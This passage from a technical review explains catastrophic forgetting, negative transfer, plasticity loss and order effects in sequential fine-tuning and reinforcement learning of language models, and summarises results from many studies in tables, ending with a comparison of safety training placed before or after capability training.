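In the linear model, a higher loss on A does not mean that the model has lost its progress, since its weights are at least as close to w* as before. Similarly, a large model that scores lower on an earlier task may not have lost the ability. An ability is erased if the weights no longer support it, so the model would have to learn it again from data. It is inaccessible if the weights still support it but the usual prompt no longer brings it out, which researchers sometimes call spurious forgetting. If a low score recovers after training on unrelated data, the ability was probably still there.

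Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, observed such a recovery. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a model with a seven-billion-parameter language component that answers questions about images, on five datasets in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and reading clocks. After every stage they tested it on all five skills and on eight other benchmarks, which covered charts, documents, diagrams and general questions about images. These are the scores, in per cent, when they trained all the weights:

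| After training on | Eight other benchmarks | Counting | Medical questions | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 76.4 | 52.4 | 36.3 | 76.0 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 54.9 | 34.8 | 76.6 |
| Counting | 62.7 | 73.0 | 3.7 | 59.0 |
| Medical questions | 73.9 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Reading text | 74.1 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 79.6 |
| Clocks | 65.5 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 68.9 |

Training on counting lowered the average on the eight benchmarks by almost 14 percentage points, and training on medical questions then restored about 11 points. The score on chart questions, one of the eight benchmarks, fell from 80.3% to 63.8% and then rose to 77.9%. Medical images could hardly have retaught the model to read charts, so most of that ability must have survived the counting stage. The model's ability to read text recovered in the same way, before it had trained on that task.

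Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on counting had changed how the model tended to answer. To test this, they asked it to caption 100 ordinary images and measured how much probability it gave to digits and number words. That probability rose during training on counting, and when it was higher, the model tended to score lower on the eight benchmarks (rank correlation −0.84 across checkpoints and training methods). When they trained only the language component, the model still recognised the objects in pictures but began to write captions saying how many there were. After the medical stage, the number bias receded and the model returned to ordinary captions.

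The damage also depended on which weights were trained. A language model's layers contain attention weights, which combine information from different parts of the input, and feed-forward weights, which have a larger direct effect on the choice of the next word. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the attention weights, accuracy on counting still reached 67.8%, and the average on the eight benchmarks stayed at 76.3%. Freezing the last five of the 28 language layers also avoided much of the drop. Both results fit the idea that training had mainly changed how the model turned its knowledge into words.

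This evidence is strong for the counting stage but does not extend to every loss in the table. After the medical stage, the eight-benchmark average was 2.6 pp below its level before counting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the medical questions introduced a milder answering bias, but they did not measure it. Accuracy on counting itself fell from 73.0% to 59.4% over the next three stages and never rose. That loss could be erasure or a series of new habits, and the experiment cannot separate them. The clock stage caused another large drop, but it came last, so no later stage could show whether the drop would reverse. When Zhu and colleagues put clocks first, they did see a recovery.

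Earlier training may also have affected how much the counting stage damaged the model. The model's average on the eight benchmarks fell by 9.0 pp when it trained on counting straight away and by 13.8 pp when it trained on birds first, although the bird stage itself had left that average almost unchanged. These are single runs, so the difference could be chance, but a stage that looks harmless on every benchmark can still change the weights in a way that makes the next stage more harmful.

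Harmon and colleagues summarise two studies that also found text-only models losing access to abilities they still had. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that fine-tuning skews a model's guess about which task the prompt calls for, while its abilities remain. *Interpretable Catastrophic Forgetting of LLM Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) attributes declines after sequential fine-tuning mainly to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

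### What happens to individual answers

Harmon and colleagues' data show how easily a change of format can look like a loss of knowledge on a test. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks, then read some of the failed answers. Larger models generally forgot less.

Several failures had little to do with the subject of the question. When asked who had been president of the United States, a model specialised in programming could answer and then continue with code that often contained further answers, which made the intended answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. When the answer options were numbers, some models trained to reason about code gave the number instead of the option's letter. A mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. The scoring counted such answers as forgetting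 if the model had previously answered correctly. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure may reflect a failure to retrieve knowledge, and that gains after training may likewise come from better access to knowledge the model already had.

Changes of format probably do not explain all of the damage. If the model had only stopped following the answer format, its mathematics scores should have fallen too, but the losses from instruction tuning were mostly in culture and general knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects come from different benchmarks, but the model may also have lost some facts.

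The breadth of the training data also seemed to affect forgetting. Among instruction-tuned models that were then trained on large sets of worked reasoning, those trained on a mixture of subjects showed low to moderate forgetting, while those trained only on code showed consistently high forgetting. Small reasoning datasets caused little forgetting of any kind. Harmon and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, so the data, starting model and training method all varied at once. They found no single factor that explained the results for the large datasets.

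### One second dataset, two different first datasets

*Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues, 2024) makes a more controlled comparison by keeping the second dataset fixed and changing the training that came before it. Some runs trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with answers, and then on MultiAlpaca, which was built by translating the seed tasks used to create Alpaca into 11 other languages. Other runs started from the "Instruct" versions of the same models, which the developers had already tuned on their own data, and then trained them on MultiAlpaca. The paper repeats the comparison with OpenOrca, another English dataset, and a partial translation of it.

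The scores below are averages over five English benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | First stage | Second stage | English before second stage | English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | MultiAlpaca | 0.343 | 0.371 |
| Mistral-7B | Developer's own | MultiAlpaca | 0.449 | 0.332 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | MultiAlpaca | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-8B | Developer's own | MultiAlpaca | 0.372 | 0.178 |
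| Mistral-7B | OpenOrca | Translated OpenOrca | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Mistral-7B | Developer's own | Translated OpenOrca | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenOrca | Translated OpenOrca | 0.337 | 0.356 |
| Llama-3-8B | Developer's own | Translated OpenOrca | 0.372 | 0.138 |

English performance improved slightly whenever the second dataset was a translated counterpart of the first, and fell sharply otherwise. Aggarwal and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the datasets' average text embeddings, using a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings, even across languages. Alpaca and MultiAlpaca scored 0.92, and OpenOrca and its translation scored 0.95. Mistral's Instruct version scored only 0.75 against MultiAlpaca, although this figure is based on the model's answers to test prompts instead of its training data.

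The Instruct models started with higher English scores, so their scores had further to fall. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in all four comparisons they also finished below the models that had started lower. The developers' tuning may also have differed from Alpaca in size and method as well as content, and any of these differences could have made its effects more fragile. Training a model on Alpaca and then on the translated OpenOrca would be a better test of whether similarity matters, because that pair's similarity score was only 0.79 and the first stage would be the same as in the runs where English improved.

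Some of the Llama scores again raise the question of whether the model lost knowledge or only access to it. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Llama scored 23% after training on Alpaca, before the second stage began. The Instruct version scored 34% before training on MultiAlpaca and 24% after. The same model finished with 60% when Aggarwal and colleagues used a form of replay, adding English examples amounting to 10% of the second dataset. That few examples could hardly have taught it 57 subjects, so much of the knowledge was probably in the weights throughout, and the low scores understated it. The Mistral results are easier to interpret because that model stayed well above chance on MMLU in every run.

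Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on English prompts before and after the second stage. In Mistral, the dissimilar pair changed the activations three to four times as much as the similar pair, mostly in the higher layers. In Llama, the gap was larger and extended through all the layers. The Mistral result resembles what Zhu and colleagues found in the last layers of their image model. Neither study shows that the change in activations caused the drop in scores, though freezing layers or mixing in English data often reduced both.

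The first stage also affected how well the second one worked. After training on MultiAlpaca, the models that had begun with Alpaca averaged 0.338 (Mistral) and 0.427 (Llama) on multilingual benchmarks, while the Instruct versions averaged 0.302 and 0.301. For Llama's Instruct version, training meant to improve multilingual skill lowered the score from 0.405 to 0.301.

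## Why can earlier training make a later dataset harder to learn?

A model can also do worse on the last dataset in a sequence than if it had trained on that dataset alone. This is called negative transfer. Forgetting cannot explain it, because no training followed that dataset. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that work on continual learning also uses "negative transfer" to mean forgetting.

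Sometimes the model only needs more training on the later dataset. In the one-weight model, twenty steps on B alone bring x to −0.88, close to B's best value of −1. After twenty steps on A, the same twenty steps on B bring x only to −0.77, and the loss on B is 0.026 instead of 0.007. Training on A had moved x farther from −1, and another twenty steps on B would almost remove the difference.

Earlier training can cause a lasting shortfall on B when B's training examples don't determine all of the model's weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and its outputs on B's training examples depend only on the first. Training on B then leaves the second weight at the value it had after training on the source. If the outputs on new examples of B also depend on the second weight, the model can fit its training data perfectly and still get the new examples wrong, however long it trains.

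### Four code tasks in every order

The cleanest supervised evidence comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?* They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model for program code released in 2020, on four tasks:

- repairing faulty Java code (122,000 examples);
- translating between Java and C# (11,500);
- finding programs that do the same thing (52,000);
- spotting vulnerable C functions (26,400).

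They trained every sequence of two, three or four tasks, 60 in all, and compared the score on the last task with that of a model trained on that task alone. They repeated each comparison on ten different splits of the data, using ten-fold cross-validation. For repair and translation, the score is BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

Training on repair first raised the translation score from 70.9 to 74.2, but training on translation first lowered the repair score from 79.6 to 76.8. The other two tasks hardly affected this pattern. Translation scores were between 73.9 and 75.1 in all 11 sequences with repair somewhere before translation, and within 0.2 points of the baseline in the four without repair. Repair scores got worse in all 11 sequences with translation somewhere before repair, and in none of the others. The loss was 2.7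 points when translation came immediately before repair and about 1.5 when both other tasks came in between, so further training removed some of the harm.

No sequence significantly improved the score on either detection task. Of the 15 sequences ending in each task, 13 significantly lowered the score for finding matching programs and 9 lowered the score for spotting vulnerabilities.

Chen and colleagues then varied the amount of data for repair and translation. These are the BLEU scores on the target:

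| Target and its training examples | No source | 1,000 source examples | All source examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, all | 70.9 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Translation, 1,000 | 24.8 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| Repair, all | 79.6 | 79.3 | 76.8 |
| Repair, 1,000 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 77.2 |

Training on the same source first hurt performance on repair when the full repair dataset was used, but improved it by 14 points when only 1,000 repair examples were used. This matches Wang and colleagues' point that almost any source looks useful when compared with a weak model trained only on the target data.

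The way the models write code may explain part of this. CodeBERT only reads the input, and a separate network, the decoder, writes the output. The decoder starts with random weights unless the model has already trained on the other writing task, in which case it starts with the weights learned there. A decoder that can already write code is a large advantage with 1,000 examples, but random weights were the better start with all the repair data. The experiment does not separate the decoder's contribution from CodeBERT's, and current language models have no untrained decoder, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to them.

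Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for the two opposite results, and none is convincing:

- **Similarity.** Repair and translation data were closer in meaning than the data for the two detection tasks (0.41 against 0.32, by CodeBERT's own embeddings). But similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why one order helps and the other harms.
- **Dataset size.** Translation had the least data and gained the most, but only from repair.
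- **Task affinity.** This measure compares losses early in training on the target. It pointed to harm in both directions, which was wrong for repair before translation.
- **Knowledge of code.** A simple classifier could detect invalid data types from the repair model's internal activations with 90% accuracy, but with only 87.8% if translation had come first. This fits the harm to repair but doesn't explain the benefit to translation.
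- **Attention.** Average attention to elements of the code was higher than the baseline where transfer helped and lower where it harmed.

Attention is the only measure that fits both results, but a measure unrelated to transfer would match both directions by chance a quarter of the time. Four tasks and one model are too few to choose between explanations.

### Features and starting points left by the source

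A feature that was useful for the source data can mislead the network on the target data. Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, found an example in networks that were trained to label words by their grammatical role in news and then fine-tuned on social media posts. In news, a capital letter is a good sign of a proper noun. One unit responded to words such as "George" and "Washington" before fine-tuning, and during fine-tuning it responded to any capitalised word, including "Man" and "Father".

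Training on news first still helped overall, because it corrected more labels than it made wrong. Meftah and colleagues use the term "hidden negative transfer" for the labels that this network got wrong but a network trained only on social media got right. Adding randomly initialized units beside the pretrained ones improved performance on four labelling tasks, which fits the idea that the pretrained units were slow to learn patterns found only in the target data.

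A poor starting point can do harm even when the model's features never change. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (Wu, Jiang and Lian, 2024) used prompt tuning, which freezes the language model and trains only a short list of vectors placed before the input. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 73.3% when the vectors started from values learned on sorting questions by topic, compared with 78.7% without that start. Everything else in the model was the same, so the harm must have come from where training started. Moving from Amazon reviews to Yelp reviews, by contrast, raised accuracy by 2.4 points. In a second set of tests with 16 examples per class, most differences were smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

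If the starting point matters, the source immediately before the target should matter most. *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning* (2023) found that when one helpful and one harmful source preceded the target, the final result was better if the helpful source came second. Two harmful sources in a row rarely did more damage than one.

### Does longer earlier training make fine-tuning harder?

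Pretraining is also an earlier stage, so too much of it could make fine-tuning harder. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were fine-tuned on instructions, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate is an unlikely cause.

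The effect did not appear in every model or task. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, although some of its other abilities declined.

They attribute the harm to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights damages a model more after longer pretraining. Near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero, moving the weights by δ raises the loss by about

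½ δ·Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, the table of curvature. If δ is random noise with variance γ² in every weight, the average rise is ½γ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. A model with a larger trace is said to be in a sharper region. In models of 15 to 90 million parameters, the damage from a fixed amount of noise grew steadily with the length of pretraining. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these models at a high, fixed learning rate, longer pretraining eventually worsened their results even on the fine-tuning task.

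Longer pretraining may be only part of the cause. The OLMo checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) examined two models whose learning rate had stayed constant for most of pretraining. Their sharpness was flat while the rate was constant and rose quickly once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

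Rofin and colleagues measured forgetting, not performance on the fine-tuning target, and say they cannot claim causality. The falling learning rate also cannot explain all of Springer and colleagues' results, because their small models all ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive when trained on more tokens. The falling learning rate and the number of pretraining tokens probably both contribute.

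Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the schedule directly. They pretrained models with either a constant or a falling learning rate, and then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. The table gives the average benchmark score with a constant rate, minus the best score with any falling schedule:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
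|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The model that looked worse before fine-tuning was better afterwards in all three comparisons. Among the 1B models, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). The gains are small and may partly reflect less forgetting rather than better learning, because the final average includes tests of general knowledge. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Stronger decay could produce a base model that was worse but improved more in fine-tuning. A developer who picks the best-scoring checkpoint at each stage may therefore not end up with the best final model.

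### Loss of plasticity

Earlier training may also make a network worse at learning any new dataset, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that this loss could be severe in long sequences of supervised tasks. It also describes related work on "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning, where early experience harms later learning.

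Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models of 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model in every test.

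Most models at first learned Vietnamese faster as training went on, because knowledge of other languages helped. Eventually all of them began to learn it more slowly. The decline started later in larger models, approximately following

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827,

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that turns tokens into vectors, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolated far beyond the models tested, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for seven billion. Three smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of dataset are not necessary. Inactive units, larger weights and changes in attention sometimes accompanied the decline, but none of them tracked it in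 every model.

Loss of plasticity probably explains little of the negative transfer between two fine-tuning datasets. Fine-tuning usually uses far fewer tokens than these experiments did, and any plasticity lost in pretraining also affects the target-only model.

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) distinguished a general loss of plasticity, the ability to learn, from harm caused by a particular earlier task. They trained simulated robot arms by reinforcement learning. An arm starting from random weights could learn to push an object past a wall almost perfectly. An arm first trained to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at the pushing task, but then largely succeeded at a third task, closing a window. A general loss of plasticity should have made the window task harder too. Four methods designed to restore plasticity did not solve the problem.

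Ahn and colleagues ran 780 experiments with two tasks each, and found that how much the first task harmed learning of the second depended on the pair of tasks, their order and the learning algorithm. To prevent this harm, they reset the network before each task and then copy what it learns into a second network that keeps the old skills. Resetting works for a small network that can learn each task from scratch, but it would erase a language model's pretraining.

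### Mathematics and chat in reinforcement learning

If earlier training has made a model settle on one way of answering, it may rarely try alternatives during on-policy reinforcement learning, even ones that would earn a higher reward. Entropy measures how much variety is left. For a choice between possible next tokens with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log p.

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06.

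Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, with a reward for correct answers, and on chat, where another model scored the answers. Each stage made two passes over about 8,000 prompts. The scores are averages over three benchmarks for each subject:

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
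| Mathematics alone | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat alone | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Pooled, half of each | 58.9 | 38.0 |

The model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than the model trained only on chat. It also scored lower on chat than the model trained in the opposite order, which had forgotten some of its chat training. On mathematics, the model trained on chat first scored only 1.3 points lower than the model trained on mathematics alone, according to the paper's text, or 0.9 points lower according to its detailed results. That gap comes entirely from a 30-problem competition, where the two models differed by about one problem. On the two larger mathematics benchmarks, the model trained on chat first did slightly better.

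Cai and colleagues call the shortfall "reasoning rigidity" and attribute it to changes in entropy, which usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model trained on mathematics first therefore entered the chat stage with less varied answers, while a model trained on chat first had more varied answers to explore in mathematics.

Such variety matters because the training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. It samples eight answers per prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a reward for correctness, this happens less than 1% of the time when the model is right half the time. When the model is right 99% or 1% of the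 time, it happens 92% of the time. Chat scores rarely tie exactly, but eight nearly identical answers still provide little information about how a different kind of answer would score. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that sampling more randomly delayed the fall in entropy during long runs but did not prevent it.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a fitted relation between entropy H and performance R:

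R = −a · exp(H) + b.

As entropy falls to zero, performance levels off at b − a, so a model that starts a training stage with little entropy has little left to gain. This relationship is a correlation, and more entropy is not always better. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that too much entropy obscures the learning signal with noise, and that a common method of preventing entropy collapse did not stop performance from stalling later.

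Cai and colleagues' results support the entropy account only in part. When they doubled the chat stage before mathematics, the mathematics score reached 61.6, slightly above mathematics-only training. But doubling the mathematics stage did not deepen the loss on chat, which ended at 39.3 instead of 38.3. The loss was also concentrated in one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score was 35.4 instead of 57.2. Creative writing, which one might expect to suffer most from a lack of variety, improved by 2 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on mathematics first did not harm chat, which scored 31.0, against 29.2 for chat alone.

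Formatting habits may be another cause. Using a looser rule for answer format during mathematics training led to lower chat scores later, and penalizing long answers led to slightly lower ones. Cai and colleagues did not vary entropy on its own, so their experiments cannot show how much of the shortfall it caused.

Supervised fine-tuning can restrict later reinforcement learning in a similar way. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a model on general instructions for different numbers of steps before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Ten steps did little harm, but more than twenty substantially reduced the final score, even though a full pass over the data would have taken nearly 800. Reinforcement learning ran for at most 100 rounds, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

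*Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of such harm to clipping, which limits each update in proportion to a token's current probability. With a 20% limit, an update gains nothing from raising a probability of 0.01 past 0.012, while a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Answers that supervised training has made rare therefore recover slowly, even when they earn high rewards.

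A model's score before reinforcement learning may not show how well it will learn from that stage. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a model given supervised training on varied examples scored 5% lower than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after both went through reinforcement learning.

### Conflicting gradients in pooled training

Pooling the mathematics and chat data removes the order of the stages, but Cai and colleagues' pooled model still did worse than both single-subject models. Even when 90% of the prompts were mathematics, it did worse at mathematics than the model trained only on mathematics. They found that the gradients for the two subjects often pointed in partly opposite directions, so a training step that helped one subject could harm the other.

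Gradient surgery changes the gradients before adding them together. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, meaning that g₁·g₂ is negative, it removes from g₁ the part that opposes g₂:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and does the same for g₂, using the original g₁. Suppose the chat gradient is (1, 0) and the mathematics gradient is (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no immediate progress on chat. After surgery the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum of (1.5 − 1, 1.5), or (0.5, 1.5), helps both subjects.

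Cai and colleagues applied gradient surgery separately to each part of the network, so that a conflict in one part would not alter the gradients elsewhere. On Qwen, the mathematics score rose from 58.9 to 60.0 and the chat score from 38.0 to 50.6, higher than with chat-only training. Applying surgery to the whole network as one unit gave 58.7 and 49.4, so most of the improvement came from the surgery itself. On Llama, separate surgery raised the chat score from 23.4 to 32.8 but lowered the mathematics score from 34.1 to 33.5.

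Gradient conflict therefore seems to have caused much of the shortfall on chat, but the result depended on which subjects were in the mixture. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third subject in Qwen's training, plain pooling scored 49.3 on chat. It averaged 44.6 across all the benchmarks, almost the same as the 45.0 with gradient surgery.

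## How large are order effects in experiments?

Researchers who train a model on the same data in different orders have measured effects ranging from well under one percentage point to more than 30. Where they tested many pairs of datasets, order had a small effect for most pairs and a very large effect for a few.

### Reinforcement learning on four kinds of problems

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran the most complete comparison for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four domains:

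- mathematics, with 500 competition problems as the test;
- science, with GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, as the test;
- logic problems about which characters always lie and which always tell the truth;
- puzzles of 36 types.

They first trained the model on every pair of domains in both orders. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two domains:

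| Better order | Average | Average in reverse order | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science | 62.1 | 51.6 | 10.5 pp |
| Logic, science | 60.6 | 59.0 | 1.6 pp |
| Puzzles, mathematics | 49.7 | 48.7 | 1.0 pp |
| Science, puzzles | 29.7 | 29.1 | 0.6 pp |
| Mathematics, logic | 85.0 | 84.5 | 0.5 pp |
| Logic, puzzles | 54.2 | 53.8 | 0.4 pp |

Order had a large effect only for the mathematics and science pair. The model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science, slightly better than models trained on each domain alone (82.8% and 38.3%). The model trained on science and then mathematics scored 77.8% on mathematics and 25.4% on science, a negative transfer gap of 5.0 percentage points on mathematics and 12.9 percentage points of forgetting on science.

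Some of the drop in science accuracy may come from how the model formatted its answers. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, but the model scored about 10% before training, so it probably often gave answers that the scoring program could not use. Training on puzzles alone raised its science score to 29%. Puzzles are very unlikely to have taught it much graduate-level science, so much of that gain may have come from better formatting.

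Two datasets can interfere with each other even when the order effect is small. Training on science lowered the logic score in either order, from 88.1% to 83.0% when science came second and to 80.5% when it came first. The order effect was only 1.6 pp because both orders did similar harm. Pooling the two datasets gave better scores on both logic and science than either order did.

Yang and colleagues then trained on mathematics, science and logic in all six orders:

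| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
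| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Pooled | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The best and worst orders differ by 13 percentage points. (The paper gives an average of 70.0% for the best order, but that order's three scores average 69.3%.) All three orders with mathematics before science did better than all three with science before mathematics. If the relative position of those two domains made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The same split appeared when Yang and colleagues replaced logic with puzzles, although the averages then ranged only from 41.4% to 47.0%.

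Training on a domain last did not give it an advantage. Mathematics and logic each had their two lowest scores when they came last. The worst logic score, 63.8%, came from a run that ended with logic, so the gap of 24 percentage points below training on logic alone is negative transfer rather than forgetting. Logic scored between 64% and 76% when science came before logic, and between 82% and 87% when science came after it.

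The pooled model had the highest average, 2.6 percentage points above the best order. It was better at science and worse at mathematics by similar amounts, so its lead came from logic. It is unclear whether pooling also beat training on logic alone, because the logic-only model scored 88.1% in the final tests but 97.7% in the training logs, which is higher than the pooled model's 95.4%.

These results come from one small model and one dataset per domain, so the effect may be specific to these science and mathematics problems and not apply to the two subjects in general. The published configuration lists a single seed and six passes over the data, but the text gives fifteen passes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the amount of mathematics and science in pretraining may matter, but they did not test this or any other mechanism.

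### A difference that appeared only at the next stage

Two orders can look equally good until the model trains on something else. In Cai and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, training on mathematics and chat in the two orders gave averages only about 1.5 points apart. They also ran sequences with a third stage, which taught the model to follow precise instructions such as avoiding commas:

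| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, mathematics, instructions | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Mathematics, chat, instructions | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 35.3 |

The average over all four columns was about 40 in the first order and 20 in the second, where the model lost almost all of its mathematics score. Its score for general abilities was higher than in the first order, so it had not broken down completely. A formatting failure could explain the low mathematics score. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues found that mathematics scores fell drastically during a later chat stage unless the mathematics stage had rewarded a strict answer format. They report only one run of each order, so a single unstable run could also explain the collapse.

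### Arithmetic and general instructions

Supervised fine-tuning on two datasets in sequence can cause heavy forgetting of the first, in either order. Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Alpaca, with five passes over each. The GSM8K score fell by 24.5 points when Alpaca came second, and the Alpaca score fell by 16.7 points when GSM8K came second. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over three runs.

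Training on the second dataset also raised scores on that dataset, by 13.4 points for Alpaca and 20.2 for GSM8K. The gain was smaller than the loss on the first dataset when Alpaca came second, and larger when GSM8K did. This comparison is rough because a point on open-ended instructions may not be worth the same as a point on arithmetic. The results are also changes during the second stage rather than final scores, so they do not measure the order effect itself.

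### Safety training before or after other training

Order matters for safety because developers often release a model with safety training, and other people then fine-tune it for their own purposes. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, compared this order with its reverse. They used Llama 2 7B without any earlier safety training, and nine pairs of datasets. Each pair had one capability dataset:

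- ARC, school science questions with lettered options;
- CommonsenseQA, everyday questions with lettered options;
- CommonsenseQA 2, statements to answer with yes or no.

It also had one safety dataset:

- ToxiGenQA, in which the model judges whether a statement about a group of people is toxic;
- BBQ, multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers;
- SaFeRDialogues, in which the model responds to someone objecting to an offensive remark.

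The table shows forgetting on the dataset used first, in percentage points. The last column is the average final accuracy when safety came second minus the average when it came first.

| Datasets | Capability forgotten | Safety forgotten | Advantage of safety second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| ARC, BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 | 20.8 |
| ARC, SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, ToxiGenQA | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
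| CommonsenseQA, BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 | 14.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2, ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 | 14.6 |
| CommonsenseQA 2, BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2, SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The model forgot more safety than capability in all nine pairs, and the average was always higher when safety came second. This advantage was below 5 percentage points in six pairs and above 14 in the other three. The pairs share datasets, so they are not nine independent tests.

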